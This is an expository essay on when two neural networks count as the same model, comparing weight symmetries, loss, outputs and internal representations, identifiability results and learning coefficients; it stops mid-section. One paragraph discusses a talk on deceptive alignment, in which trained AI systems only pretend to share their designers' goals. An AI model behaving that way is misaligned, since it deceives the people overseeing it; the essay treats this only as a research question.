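# When two neural networks count as the same model: comparing weights, loss, outputs and internal computation

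## What it can mean for two networks to be the same

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes through a series of layers made of simple units. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by some of the parameters, adds others, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible label. Listed in a fixed order, the parameters form a vector θ, which is a point in a parameter space with one dimension per parameter. Training starts at some point in that space, usually a random one, and adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples.

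Training the same architecture twice from different random starting points produces two networks with different weights. The two networks may still reach nearly the same loss and give the same output on nearly every input. Whether they are the same model depends on whether one compares their weights, their loss, their outputs, or the internal steps that produce those outputs. Researchers use all four comparisons, and the results often conflict.

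These criteria conflict largely because the map from parameters to functions is many-to-one. The realized function of θ is the input-output function that a network with parameters θ computes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey this map in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* and use the standard name, fiber, for the set of all parameters with the same realized function. In many architectures, a fiber contains infinitely many points. Statisticians would say that the weights are un-identified. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that input-output behaviour can identify the weights only up to a class of equivalent weights.

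### A network with two parameters

The smallest useful example has one hidden unit and two parameters, w and a:

f(x) = a · max(0, wx)

The weight w multiplies the input, the function max(0, ·) replaces negative values with zero, and a multiplies the result. This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is very common in practice. Network A has (w, a) = (1, 1), network B has (10, 0.1) and network C has (1, 1.1).

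A and B compute the same function, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, but they are √(9² + 0.9²) ≈ 9.04 apart in parameter space. A and C are only 0.1 apart, yet C's output is 10% larger than A's on every positive input. So the network closer to A in parameter space is the one whose outputs differ from A's.

A and B give the same outputs because multiplying w by any positive α multiplies the hidden value by α, and dividing a by α cancels the change. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call this an α-scale transformation, and they call two parameter settings observationally equivalent when both yield the same prediction on every input. The fiber through A is the curve wa = 1 with w positive, which extends to infinity at both ends. The fiber of the zero function instead consists of the two lines w = 0 and a = 0, which cross at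 the origin.

In larger networks, fibers differ in dimension as well as shape, even within a single parameter space. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and seven parameters. For one pattern of signs among the parameters, five independent numbers determine the function, so the fiber is two-dimensional near each point with that pattern. For another pattern, one hidden unit has no effect on the output, two numbers determine the function, and the fiber through the point is five-dimensional.

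### The four standards

In their plainest form the standards take one sentence each.

- Weights: two networks are the same if a symmetry carries the parameters of one onto those of the other, where a symmetry is a transformation of the parameters, such as renumbering the hidden units, that leaves the realized function unchanged on every input.
- Loss: two networks are the same if they have the same loss on a stated set of examples.
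- Outputs: two networks are the same if they return the same output for every input in a stated set.
- Internal computation: two networks are the same if they reach their outputs through the same intermediate steps.

The table shows the three small networks on the input x = 2, with 2.1 as the right answer and squared error as the loss.

| Network | (w, a) | Hidden value | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
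| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| B | (10, 0.1) | 20 | 2 | 0.01 |
| C | (1, 1.1) | 2 | 2.2 | 0.01 |

All three networks have the same loss, A and B have the same output, and A and C have the same hidden value. This is true for every positive x if the right answer is 1.05x.

### Which standard implies which

Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights perform the same computation, so they have the same outputs and loss. Because of symmetries, networks with different weights can also share outputs and loss. A and B, for example, differ only by a rescaling, so their outputs and loss match, but their hidden values differ by a factor of ten. They count as internally the same only under a comparison that ignores scale.

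The weight standard also needs a stated list of symmetries. If every function-preserving transformation counted as a symmetry, then so would one that swaps any two settings that compute the same function and leaves the rest of parameter space alone. The weight standard would then be equivalent to the output standard. If the list contains only rescaling and renumbering, equal outputs do not imply equal weights up to symmetry. For example, the settings (0, 5) and (3, 0) both compute the zero function, but no rescaling turns one into the other.

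Equal outputs do imply equal loss. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) prove this as a short lemma in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*. The loss on each example depends on the parameters only through the network's output there, so networks with equal outputs have the same loss on every example and therefore the same average loss. The lemma covers only this average loss. Many training runs minimize the loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and that sum can differ between networks with identical outputs. For example, the penalty w² + a² is 2 for A and 100.01 for B.

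The converse is false, since A and C can have equal loss but different outputs. When the right answer is 1.05x, A falls short by 0.05x and C overshoots by 0.05x, so their squared errors are equal. If the right answer is x instead, A's loss is zero and C's is not. Whether two networks have equal loss therefore depends on the labels as well as the networks. Classifiers are similar. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn, the expected disagreement between two models' predictions, can never exceed the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers that each get 10% of the test inputs wrong could disagree on anywhere from none to 20% of them, and we can't tell how many from their accuracy alone.

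Internal computation is harder to place in this order. If two networks match at every step, including the last, their outputs are trivially equal. But researchers usually compare representations, the vectors of activations that inputs produce at one chosen layer, and equal representations neither imply equal outputs nor follow from them. A and C have the same hidden value but different outputs, while A and B have the same output but different hidden values. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show that both cases occur in two-layer linear networks, where the output is W₂W₁x and the representation is W₁x. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the representation but leaves the output the same. Changing only W₂ can change the output but leaves the representation the same.

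*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The apparent contradiction with the earlier result arises because the two papers use "functional" differently. In the later paper, it refers to the information about a task that a representation preserves, regardless of how the network's own last layer uses it. By that definition A and C are alike, since anyone could refit a.

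The phrase "the same steps" also raises an older difficulty. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) points out that a test of outputs alone would treat an efficient method for finding a minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects a network) as the same as a brute-force search through all the possibilities. Requiring identical code, on the other hand, would separate programs that differ only in trivial wording. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion of two algorithms being the same. One of their examples is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which can be written with division or with repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether those are one algorithm or two, even though every step is in plain view. The steps of a large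 neural network are not, so a claim that two networks compute in the same way has to state its level of detail.

### All inputs or a dataset

On negative inputs, A, B and C all have a hidden value of 0 and an output of 0. The three would therefore be the same by loss, outputs and internal computation on a dataset of negative numbers, although C lies outside A's fiber. Zhao and colleagues explain that agreement on all inputs implies agreement on every dataset and distribution of inputs, but that agreement on one dataset or distribution does not imply agreement on all inputs. An intermediate condition, agreement "almost everywhere", lets outputs differ on a set of inputs whose total probability is zero. Honavar and colleagues note that their results still hold under this condition. Equality of averages over a distribution is much weaker, because individual outputs can change as long as the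 changes cancel.

The outputs on a finite dataset can leave a network's parameters largely undetermined. According to Grigsby and colleagues, the number of independent directions in which a small parameter change alters the outputs on a batch of inputs is at most the number of outputs times the number of inputs. For a network with a million parameters and ten outputs, evaluated on a thousand inputs, that is at most 10,000 directions. In the remaining 990,000 or more, the outputs on those inputs do not change, to first order. Some of these directions may be true symmetries, but others can change the network's outputs on inputs outside the dataset.

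Checking agreement on all inputs is possible in principle. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) translate two networks into logical formulas and use an automated solver to look for an input on which they differ. If no such input exists, the networks are equivalent. The method did not scale to the usual networks for MNIST, a small benchmark of handwritten digits. So when researchers say that two large networks "have the same outputs", they nearly always mean on some sample of inputs.

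### Same and nearly the same

Independently trained networks rarely match exactly, so "the same" usually means "within some tolerance". Exact sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches D, then A matches D. It sorts networks into non-overlapping classes, such as fibers. Closeness within a tolerance need not be transitive, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues observe. For example, with w still at 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, suppose two networks count as nearly the same if their outputs never differ by more than 0.15. Then a = 1 is nearly the same as a = 1.1, and a = 1.1 is nearly the same as a = 1.2, but the outputs for a = 1 and a = 1.2 differ by as much as 0.2.

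A tolerance defines a neighbourhood around one chosen network, the anchor network, and a different anchor has a different neighbourhood, so "nearly the same model" does not name a class of networks. Grouping any two networks linked by a chain of near-matches would produce classes, but it would merge far too much. Steps of 0.1 lead from a = 1 to a = 1,000, and every network along the way would count as the same.

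Discrete outputs are a partial exception, because the relation "picks the same top label on every input" is transitive even when the scores behind the labels differ. If two networks can disagree on up to 1% of inputs and still count as the same, the relation is no longer transitive, because the first and third networks in a chain can disagree on 2%. Comparing internal computation raises the same problem. Blass and colleagues give cases in which a sequence of tiny modifications connects two quite different algorithms, with no obvious step at which one turns into the other. For this sort of reason, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs that compute the same function.

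The implications between the standards also weaken when the matches are only approximate. Close weights do give close outputs on a bounded range of inputs. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) recalls that, near any given setting of the weights, the outputs change by at most a constant times the change in weights. But the constant depends on the setting. For example, raising a by 0.1 changes A's output by 10% and doubles B's.

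It is even less safe to infer close weights from close outputs. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that some sequences of networks have outputs that converge uniformly to zero while the weights grow without bound, whichever weights are chosen to produce those outputs. Choosing a different representative from each fiber therefore can't bring the weights close to those of the zero function. Close outputs don't guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to the data and still have dissimilar representations.

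### Where the choice enters

Researchers often assume one of these standards without naming it when they describe trained networks. A "flat minimum" is a region of low loss whose width depends on distances between weights. A "basin" may mean a set of parameters with low loss or a set with similar behaviour. Researchers usually call two trained networks "connected" because the loss stays low on a path between them, but the outputs may still change along that path. An explanation of how a network works is a claim about internal computation, even when the evidence for it comes from outputs.

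The phrase "model space" can leave the same choice unstated. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks whether training would tend to produce systems that only pretend to share their designers' goals. When a listener asked what "model space" meant, Hubinger replied that it was usually "either about the weight space or about the function space", with functions taken over all inputs, and that for one argument it was the space of functions restricted to the training data. In part of the talk, he compares how many models of each kind exist and says that essentially one has exactly the designers' goals built in. That count could be right for functions but not for parameter settings, because even the two-parameter network has infinitely many settings for every function it can compute. Comparing kinds of model by their parameter settings therefore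 means comparing volumes of parameter space.

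## Same weights, up to symmetry

Developers store, edit and further train a model's weights. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes weights as reusable artifacts that people inspect, adapt, merge and use as data for training other models. This is a good reason to compare weights when checking whether two files hold the same reusable object.

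Matching weights also guarantee matching outputs on inputs that nobody has tried, which no test on a sample of inputs can do. Checking the weights takes one pass through two lists of numbers. Testing outputs would give the same assurance only if it covered every input, and there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Two networks with equal weights also stay identical if they go through exactly the same further training, which is not guaranteed when only their outputs are equal.

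Exact matches are rare between independently trained networks, however, so the standard is only useful with a catalogue of the differences to ignore.

### The catalogue of symmetries

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of added constants called biases, and σ applies the same nonlinear rule to each hidden unit. Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Renumbering the units changes nothing as long as each unit keeps its own weights. For any permutation matrix P, the replacement is

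W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and the numbers for different layers multiply.

ReLU units also allow the rescaling that turns network A, with (w, a) = (1, 1), into network B, with (10, 0.1). If D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, the replacement for a whole layer is

W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹

Units that use the S-shaped function tanh do not allow rescaling. They allow a change of sign instead, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

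Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have further symmetries. They represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and an attention layer moves information between tokens. The layer is a sum of parts called heads. If X has one row per token, a head computes

softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √k) XW_V W_O

where k is the head's internal width and softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect the result only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, affect it only through W_V W_O. So for any invertible matrices M and N, these replacements preserve the function:

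W_Q → W_Q M, W_K → W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ

W_V → W_V N, W_O → N⁻¹W_O

M and N each have k² free numbers. With k = 64, that makes 8,192 per head and about 1.2 million in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) avoids choosing M and N by comparing the two products directly. Renumbering the heads is also a symmetry.

Architectural details can reduce these freedoms. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026), the encoding cuts the query-key freedom from k² to k numbers per head, or from 4,096 to 64 in the example.

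The last entry in the catalogue concerns the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its result. Before a layer reads the stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation G does not change a vector's length, so

RMSNorm(XG) = RMSNorm(X)G

One can therefore rotate the whole stream by an orthogonal matrix G. Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WG, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes GᵀW. G must be the same throughout the network. For a stream of width 768, G has 294,528 free parameters. RMSNorm usually includes a learned multiplier for each coordinate, which Li and Shen fold into the next matrix before rotating the stream. They treat LayerNorm, an older variant that also subtracts the mean, similarly.

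Papers differ in which symmetries they list. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) includes permutations of the residual coordinates but no other rotations. Two transformers that differ by a general rotation therefore have the same weights up to symmetry under Li and Shen's list, but not under this one.

### Distance after alignment

For networks that do not match exactly, the natural measure is the smallest distance that any listed symmetry can achieve:

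d(θ, θ′) = min over g of ‖θ − g·θ′‖

Here g runs over the symmetries, and g·θ′ is the second network's parameters after applying g. Finding the best g is called alignment. Li and Shen compute the best rotation of the residual stream directly with a standard matrix factorization. They match heads by comparing their query-key and value-output products, and match the hidden units of the other layers by solving an assignment problem, which pairs units to maximize their total similarity. Each step depends on the others, so the procedure repeats them. It may not find the true minimum, so the distance it gives is an upper bound on that minimum.

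Alignment works well in the two-parameter example. It reduces the distance between A and B from 9.04 to 0, and the distance between A and C, which has parameters (1, 1.1), from 0.1 to 0.069. B, which computes the same function as A, is now closer to A than C is.

Applying the same permutation or rotation to both networks leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the minimum is a proper distance between classes of equivalent weights. Rescaling both networks does change their distance, so the minimum can depend on which equivalent weights are chosen. If only C may move along its fiber, it comes within 0.069 of A and within 0.01 of B, even though A and B compute the same function. If both networks may move, there is no minimum, because the settings (t, 1/t) and (t, 1.1/t) compute the same functions as A and C, respectively, and the distance between them approaches zero as t grows.

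One fix is to choose one representative of each fiber before measuring, such as the setting with w = a. This gives 0.069 for A and C and for B and C, but the number then depends on how we choose the representative as well as on the networks.

### When the function determines the weights

Alignment can remove only differences that come from the listed symmetries. A network is identifiable if every network with the same architecture that computes the same function has the same weights, up to those symmetries. For an identifiable network, the weight and output standards agree, provided that the outputs match on all inputs.

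In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that in networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, the function determines the weights up to permutations and sign flips of the hidden units. The theorem assumes that the network is minimal: no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. The theorem fails without this assumption, because a hidden unit with outgoing weight zero can have any incoming weights. Charles Fefferman proved a similar result for deep tanh networks in 1994, under conditions that almost all weights satisfy.

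ReLU networks need a different argument. Their functions consist of flat pieces that meet along creases, and each hidden unit makes a crease where its input crosses zero. A first-layer unit's crease is straight, while a later unit's crease bends where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer. Given the whole function, one can often tell from the bends which layer a crease belongs to, and the crease's position then gives the unit's incoming weights up to a constant factor.

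Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, used this geometry to study architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and positive rescaling, so no other transformation preserves the function of every network in the architecture. The theorem proves that some networks in each architecture are identifiable, but not that all of them are.

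In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out another restriction. Phuong and Lampert compare their constructed network only with generic ones, which leaves out a negligible set of weight settings where creases line up or cancel in exceptional ways. Their theorem does not rule out that one of these settings gives the same function.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives a condition under which a network's outputs on a limited set of inputs determine its weights up to permutation and rescaling. When the condition holds, two networks that agree on that set agree on every input. The set has to reveal enough of the creases in the network's function, so an ordinary list of test examples may not be enough.

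### Hidden symmetries

A hidden symmetry is a change of weights that preserves the function but does not come from permutation and positive rescaling. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units. Writing σ for the ReLU function, the two networks are

f₁(x, y) = σ(x + y − 2) + σ(−x − 1) + σ(−y − 1) − 6

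f₂(x, y) = σ(−x − y + 2) + σ(x + 1) + σ(y + 1) − 10

Each hidden unit in f₂ has the same incoming weights and bias as its counterpart in f₁, but with the signs reversed. Because σ(u) − σ(−u) = u, reversing one unit changes the output by a linear function. Here the three linear functions add up to −4, and the change in the final constant cancels this. The networks give the same output for every input, but at x = y = 0 all three hidden units are inactive in f₁ and active in f₂. f₁ also meets the conditions of a lemma in a 2023 paper by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, but the example contradicts the lemma's conclusion.

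For networks with one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan proves that this identity is the only source of symmetries beyond a few obvious ones, such as those from inactive or duplicate units. Networks without hidden symmetries are also dense, meaning that one lies arbitrarily close to any setting of the weights. In the example, a small change to one incoming weight of f₁ breaks the cancellation.

With more layers, hidden symmetries can survive small changes. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers, the first of which is no wider than the input. They prove that a generic network of this kind fails to be identifiable exactly when the second hidden layer meets at least one of these conditions:

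- Some unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs are never negative, so it never becomes active.
- Some unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always active and acts as a linear function, so the network has other ways to produce its contribution.
- Every unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, while its other weights and its bias are negative. The second layer then responds only when that first-layer unit is well past its crease. The crease is invisible in the output, and one can move it and adjust the second-layer biases to compensate.

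Since identifiability depends only on signs, the share of identifiable networks is easy to calculate. If all signs are equally likely, 53% of settings are identifiable when both hidden layers have two units, and 99% when both have ten. These shares may not hold for trained networks, because training does not draw weights at random. The classification also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two generic networks of this kind compute the same function.

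Grillo and Montúfar cover far more architectures but describe the fibers less completely. They prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable networks, so these networks remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change to their weights. Their comparison includes the exceptional settings that Phuong and Lampert left out. The maximum number of independent directions in which the function can change is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Rescaling removes one direction per hidden unit.

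Grillo and Montúfar also show that minimality, which is enough in Sussmann's theorem, does not determine a ReLU network's weights up to permutation and rescaling. Suppose that two units in the last hidden layer are active on every input. Together they act as a linear map, so one can mix them with any 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity and undo the mixing in the next layer. The matrix has four free numbers and rescaling accounts for two, which leaves two hidden directions. Grillo and Montúfar find open sets of such networks that are minimal, meaning that no smaller version of the architecture computes the same function.

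Nobody knows whether every ReLU architecture with a layer of width one has identifiable weights, and Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some have none. Nobody has fully described which weight settings compute the same function in networks with two hidden layers whose first layer is wider than the input, or in networks with three or more hidden layers. The share of weight settings that are identifiable is also unknown for most architectures.

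For transformers, the proofs cover individual parts. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) proves that the head symmetries in the catalogue form the maximal symmetry group of a single multi-head attention layer. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) say that identifiability is an open problem for several layers of ordinary, nonlinear attention. So two language models that match up to the known symmetries have the same function, but models that don't match could also have the same function.

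### Same function, different training

Two networks with the same function can respond differently to the same training. For example, network A has weights (w, a) = (1, 1), network B has weights (10, 0.1), and both are trained on input 1 with target 2, loss ½(aw − 2)² and step size 0.01. Both start with output 1. The gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to w and a, is (aw − 2) · (a, w), or (−1, −1) for A and (−0.1, −10) for B. Each parameter moves by 0.01 times its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss.

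| Network | Before | After one step | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1.01, 1.01) | 1 | 1.0201 |
| B | (10, 0.1) | (10.001, 0.2) | 1 | 2.0002 |

B has essentially reached the target, while A has covered 2% of the distance. Predicting this difference before training would have required the raw weights, because the two networks had identical outputs and the distance between their weights after alignment was zero.

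Two networks that differ by a permutation or a rotation do stay equal in function under plain gradient descent, because each step preserves the permutation or rotation that relates them. Networks that differ by a rescaling, or by a general invertible change inside attention heads, may not stay equal. The result also depends on the optimizer. Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, preserves permutations but not rotations in general. The natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the outputs, would move both A and B to an output of about 1.01. Anyone who plans to train a network further should therefore ignore fewer differences than someone who only wants to run it.

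Starting weights can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. A and B don't show this, since with small enough steps both end with output 2, but a slightly larger example does. Suppose we add a second output with its own weight b, so that on input 1 the outputs are aw and bw. A teacher network starts at (w, a, b) = (1, 1, 1) and takes the training step above on its first output. Its weights become (1.01, 1.01, 1) and its outputs become 1.0201 and 1.01. The second output changes because both outputs share w.

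Now a student network trains to copy only the teacher's second output, in very small steps, until it reaches 1.01. The result for the first output, which the student never sees, depends on where the student starts:

| Student's starting weights (w, a, b) | Outputs before | Outputs after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), same as the teacher | 1 and 1 | 1.005 and 1.01 |
| (10, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 and 1 | 1.000001 and 1.01 |
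| (0.1, 10, 10) | 1 and 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 |

All three students start with the same function and fit the same data equally well, but they end with different functions. The student that shares the teacher's starting weights moves about a quarter of the way towards the teacher's first output, the second hardly moves, and the third moves about halfway, so sharing the teacher's weights does not produce the largest effect here. The size of the effect depends on how the change is split between w, which both outputs use, and b.

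The split depends on the starting scales because training in very small steps keeps w² − b² constant. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove a matrix version of this rule for ReLU units that are always active. They also show that the symmetries that come from invisible creases have no conserved quantity of this kind.

### How far alignment answers the main objection

The usual objection to comparing weights is that the raw distance between two networks' weights can be large when they compute the same function, as with A and B, and small when they compute different functions, as with A and C.

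Alignment solves much of the first problem because it removes any distance that comes from a listed symmetry, if the search finds the right one. It does not remove distance that comes from hidden symmetries, and no permutation or positive rescaling makes the weights of f₁ and f₂ match. When two functions are close but not equal, even the closest weights from their fibers can be far apart, as the sequence of networks in the previous section showed. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note that researchers have proved a more favourable result for some ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, but it requires the slopes of the two functions to be close as well as their values.

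Alignment does much less about the second problem, that networks with close weights can have different outputs. The minimum over symmetries is never larger than the raw distance, so alignment can't move such networks further apart. B and the setting (10, 0.2) are 0.1 apart, although the second has twice the output. Choosing the representatives with w = a helps in this case, because it gives (1, 1) and about (1.41, 1.41), which are 0.59 apart. But in a network that classifies images, a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every image still counts as much as one attached to a pixel that varies, even though only the second can affect the outputs for those images. A distance that accounts for this has to use the inputs as well as the weights.

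## Same loss

A network's loss depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every image doesn't affect the loss. The loss is also a single number, which makes it easy to compare networks with different architectures, whose weights don't share a parameter space.

### The case for equal loss

The examples affect training only through the loss. If two settings of the weights have the same loss on the examples, the examples give no reason to prefer either.

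Bayesian statistics makes this precise. Let φ(θ) be a prior, which is a probability density over parameters before any data arrive, and let L(θ) be the average negative log probability that the network gives to the right answers. After n examples, the posterior density is proportional to

φ(θ) · exp(−nL(θ))

Two parameter settings with the same loss and the same prior density have the same posterior density, even if they compute different functions. If the loss is the same everywhere in two regions of parameter space, and one region has 1,000 times the prior volume of the other, the odds in its favor are 1,000 to 1 both before and after seeing the data.

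Evidence also suggests that loss predicts much else about a language model. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For a given set of training text, the points lay close to a single curve. Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings hardly moved the curve, nor did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) also found that models with lower loss did better on benchmarks, whether they trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text.

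*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) states that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss per token. Its appendix makes the weaker claim that such models have a similar distribution of capabilities around a possibly noisy curve.

The condition about data is essential, because the curve shifted substantially when Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training text. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) likewise reports that open models with the same validation loss can perform differently on downstream tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that, at the same loss, larger models did better than smaller ones, and standard training did better than a deliberately adversarial procedure. So equal loss is a good but imperfect guide to average performance among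 models with the same data and ordinary training.

### Level sets and basins

A loss level set contains all parameters with the same loss. Take the two-parameter network from the first section with w positive, and train it on input 1 with right answer 1. Its loss is

L = ½(aw − 1)²

The level set for loss 0 is the curve aw = 1, which is the fiber through network A at (1, 1). The level set for loss 0.005 consists of two curves, aw = 0.9 and aw = 1.1, and networks on different curves compute different functions. The loss neighbourhood of A with tolerance 0.005 is the strip between these curves, including the curves themselves.

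Researchers often call such a region of uniformly low loss a basin, but they also use the word for the much larger set of points that flow into it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish these two meanings in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They also point out that a 2020 definition by Huang and colleagues, which takes the points in a neighbourhood of a minimum with loss below a cutoff, leaves "neighbourhood" undefined.

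The two meanings differ greatly even in the small example. Gradient descent in very small steps takes (2, 2) to (1, 1), so (2, 2) belongs to the basin in the second sense, although its loss is 4.5. The same process takes every setting with both weights positive to the curve aw = 1, and the loss of these settings has no upper limit. A claim that two networks "lie in the same basin" could therefore mean that both have low loss, or only that training would take both to the same low-loss region.

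### The learning coefficient

Let L be the average loss over the whole distribution of examples. The loss neighbourhood of a minimum is the set of nearby parameters where L exceeds its value at the minimum by less than a tolerance ε. The volume of this neighbourhood, V(ε), depends on ε, so any single figure for it partly reflects the choice of ε. The learning coefficient instead describes how quickly V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

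With one parameter x and loss L = ½x², the loss is below ε when x lies between −√(2ε) and √(2ε), an interval whose length is proportional to √ε. With d parameters and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the region where the loss is below ε is an ellipsoid. Each of its d widths is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The exponent of ε in the volume is called the learning coefficient, λ, and for an ordinary minimum λ = d/2.

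The example has two parameters, so an ordinary minimum would have λ = 1. But the minima of ½(aw − 1)² form a curve. To keep the area finite, restrict w to values between ½ and 2, and a to values between 0 and 3. The loss is below ε when aw is within √(2ε) of 1. For a given w, a can then vary over an interval of length 2√(2ε)/w. Adding up these lengths from w = ½ to w = 2 gives, for small ε,

V(ε) = 2 ln 4 · √(2ε) ≈ 3.92 √ε

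The exponent is ½, so λ = ½. The table compares this valley with the bowl ½(w − 1)² + ½(a − 1)², whose low-loss region is a disc of area 2πε.

| Tolerance ε | Area for the bowl, λ = 1 | Area for the valley, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0314 | 0.277 |
| 0.00005 | 0.000314 | 0.0277 |

A tolerance 100 times smaller cuts the bowl's area by a factor of 100 and the valley's by only 10. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a point in the region when the tolerance halves, which is one bit for the bowl and half a bit for the valley.

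When some directions leave the loss completely unchanged and all the others are quadratic, λ is half the number of parameters minus half the number of free directions. For the valley, this gives (2 − 1)/2 = ½. Minima can be degenerate in other ways too. The loss (aw − 1)⁴ has the same minima as (aw − 1)², but it is flatter across the valley and has λ = ¼. Curves of minima can also cross, as they do for the zero function, where the loss is proportional to (aw)² on inputs 1 and −1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses this loss as an example of a singular one. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region with (aw)² below ε has area

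4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The exponent is still ½, but the logarithm makes the area larger than a single valley would have. Lau and colleagues give the general law, which they adapt from the statistician Sumio Watanabe:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 for the valley and 2 for the crossing lines. They also prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, so network B, at (10, 0.1), has the same coefficient as A.

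The coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics because it sets the total posterior weight of a region. With n examples, the factor exp(−nL) makes parameters negligible once their loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum. The weight that remains is roughly exp(−nL*) times V(1/n), where L* is the minimum loss. Its negative logarithm is, to leading order,

nL* + λ log n

If two regions have the same minimum loss but coefficients of ½ and 1, the first has about 1,000 times the weight of the second after a million examples, ignoring constant factors. A lower coefficient can also outweigh a higher loss until there is enough data. If one region's loss is 0.01 higher but its coefficient is 15 lower, it has more weight until about 14,000 examples, and the other region has more weight after that.

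The Bayesian argument therefore supports the loss standard only for single points. Two settings of the weights with equal loss and prior density have equal posterior density, but two regions with equal minimum loss can have very different posterior probabilities. It is also unclear how well the argument describes ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* lists as an open question whether this geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. Scherlis and Belrose think training real networks probably does not amount to sampling from the posterior.

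### Learning coefficients and compression

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient of a large language model exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates for Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same text in the same order. The experiments used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and most of them used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000.

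From each checkpoint θ*, they took small gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards θ*. The estimate comes from the average loss of the networks visited along the way:

λ̂ = nβ · (average L(θ) − L(θ*))

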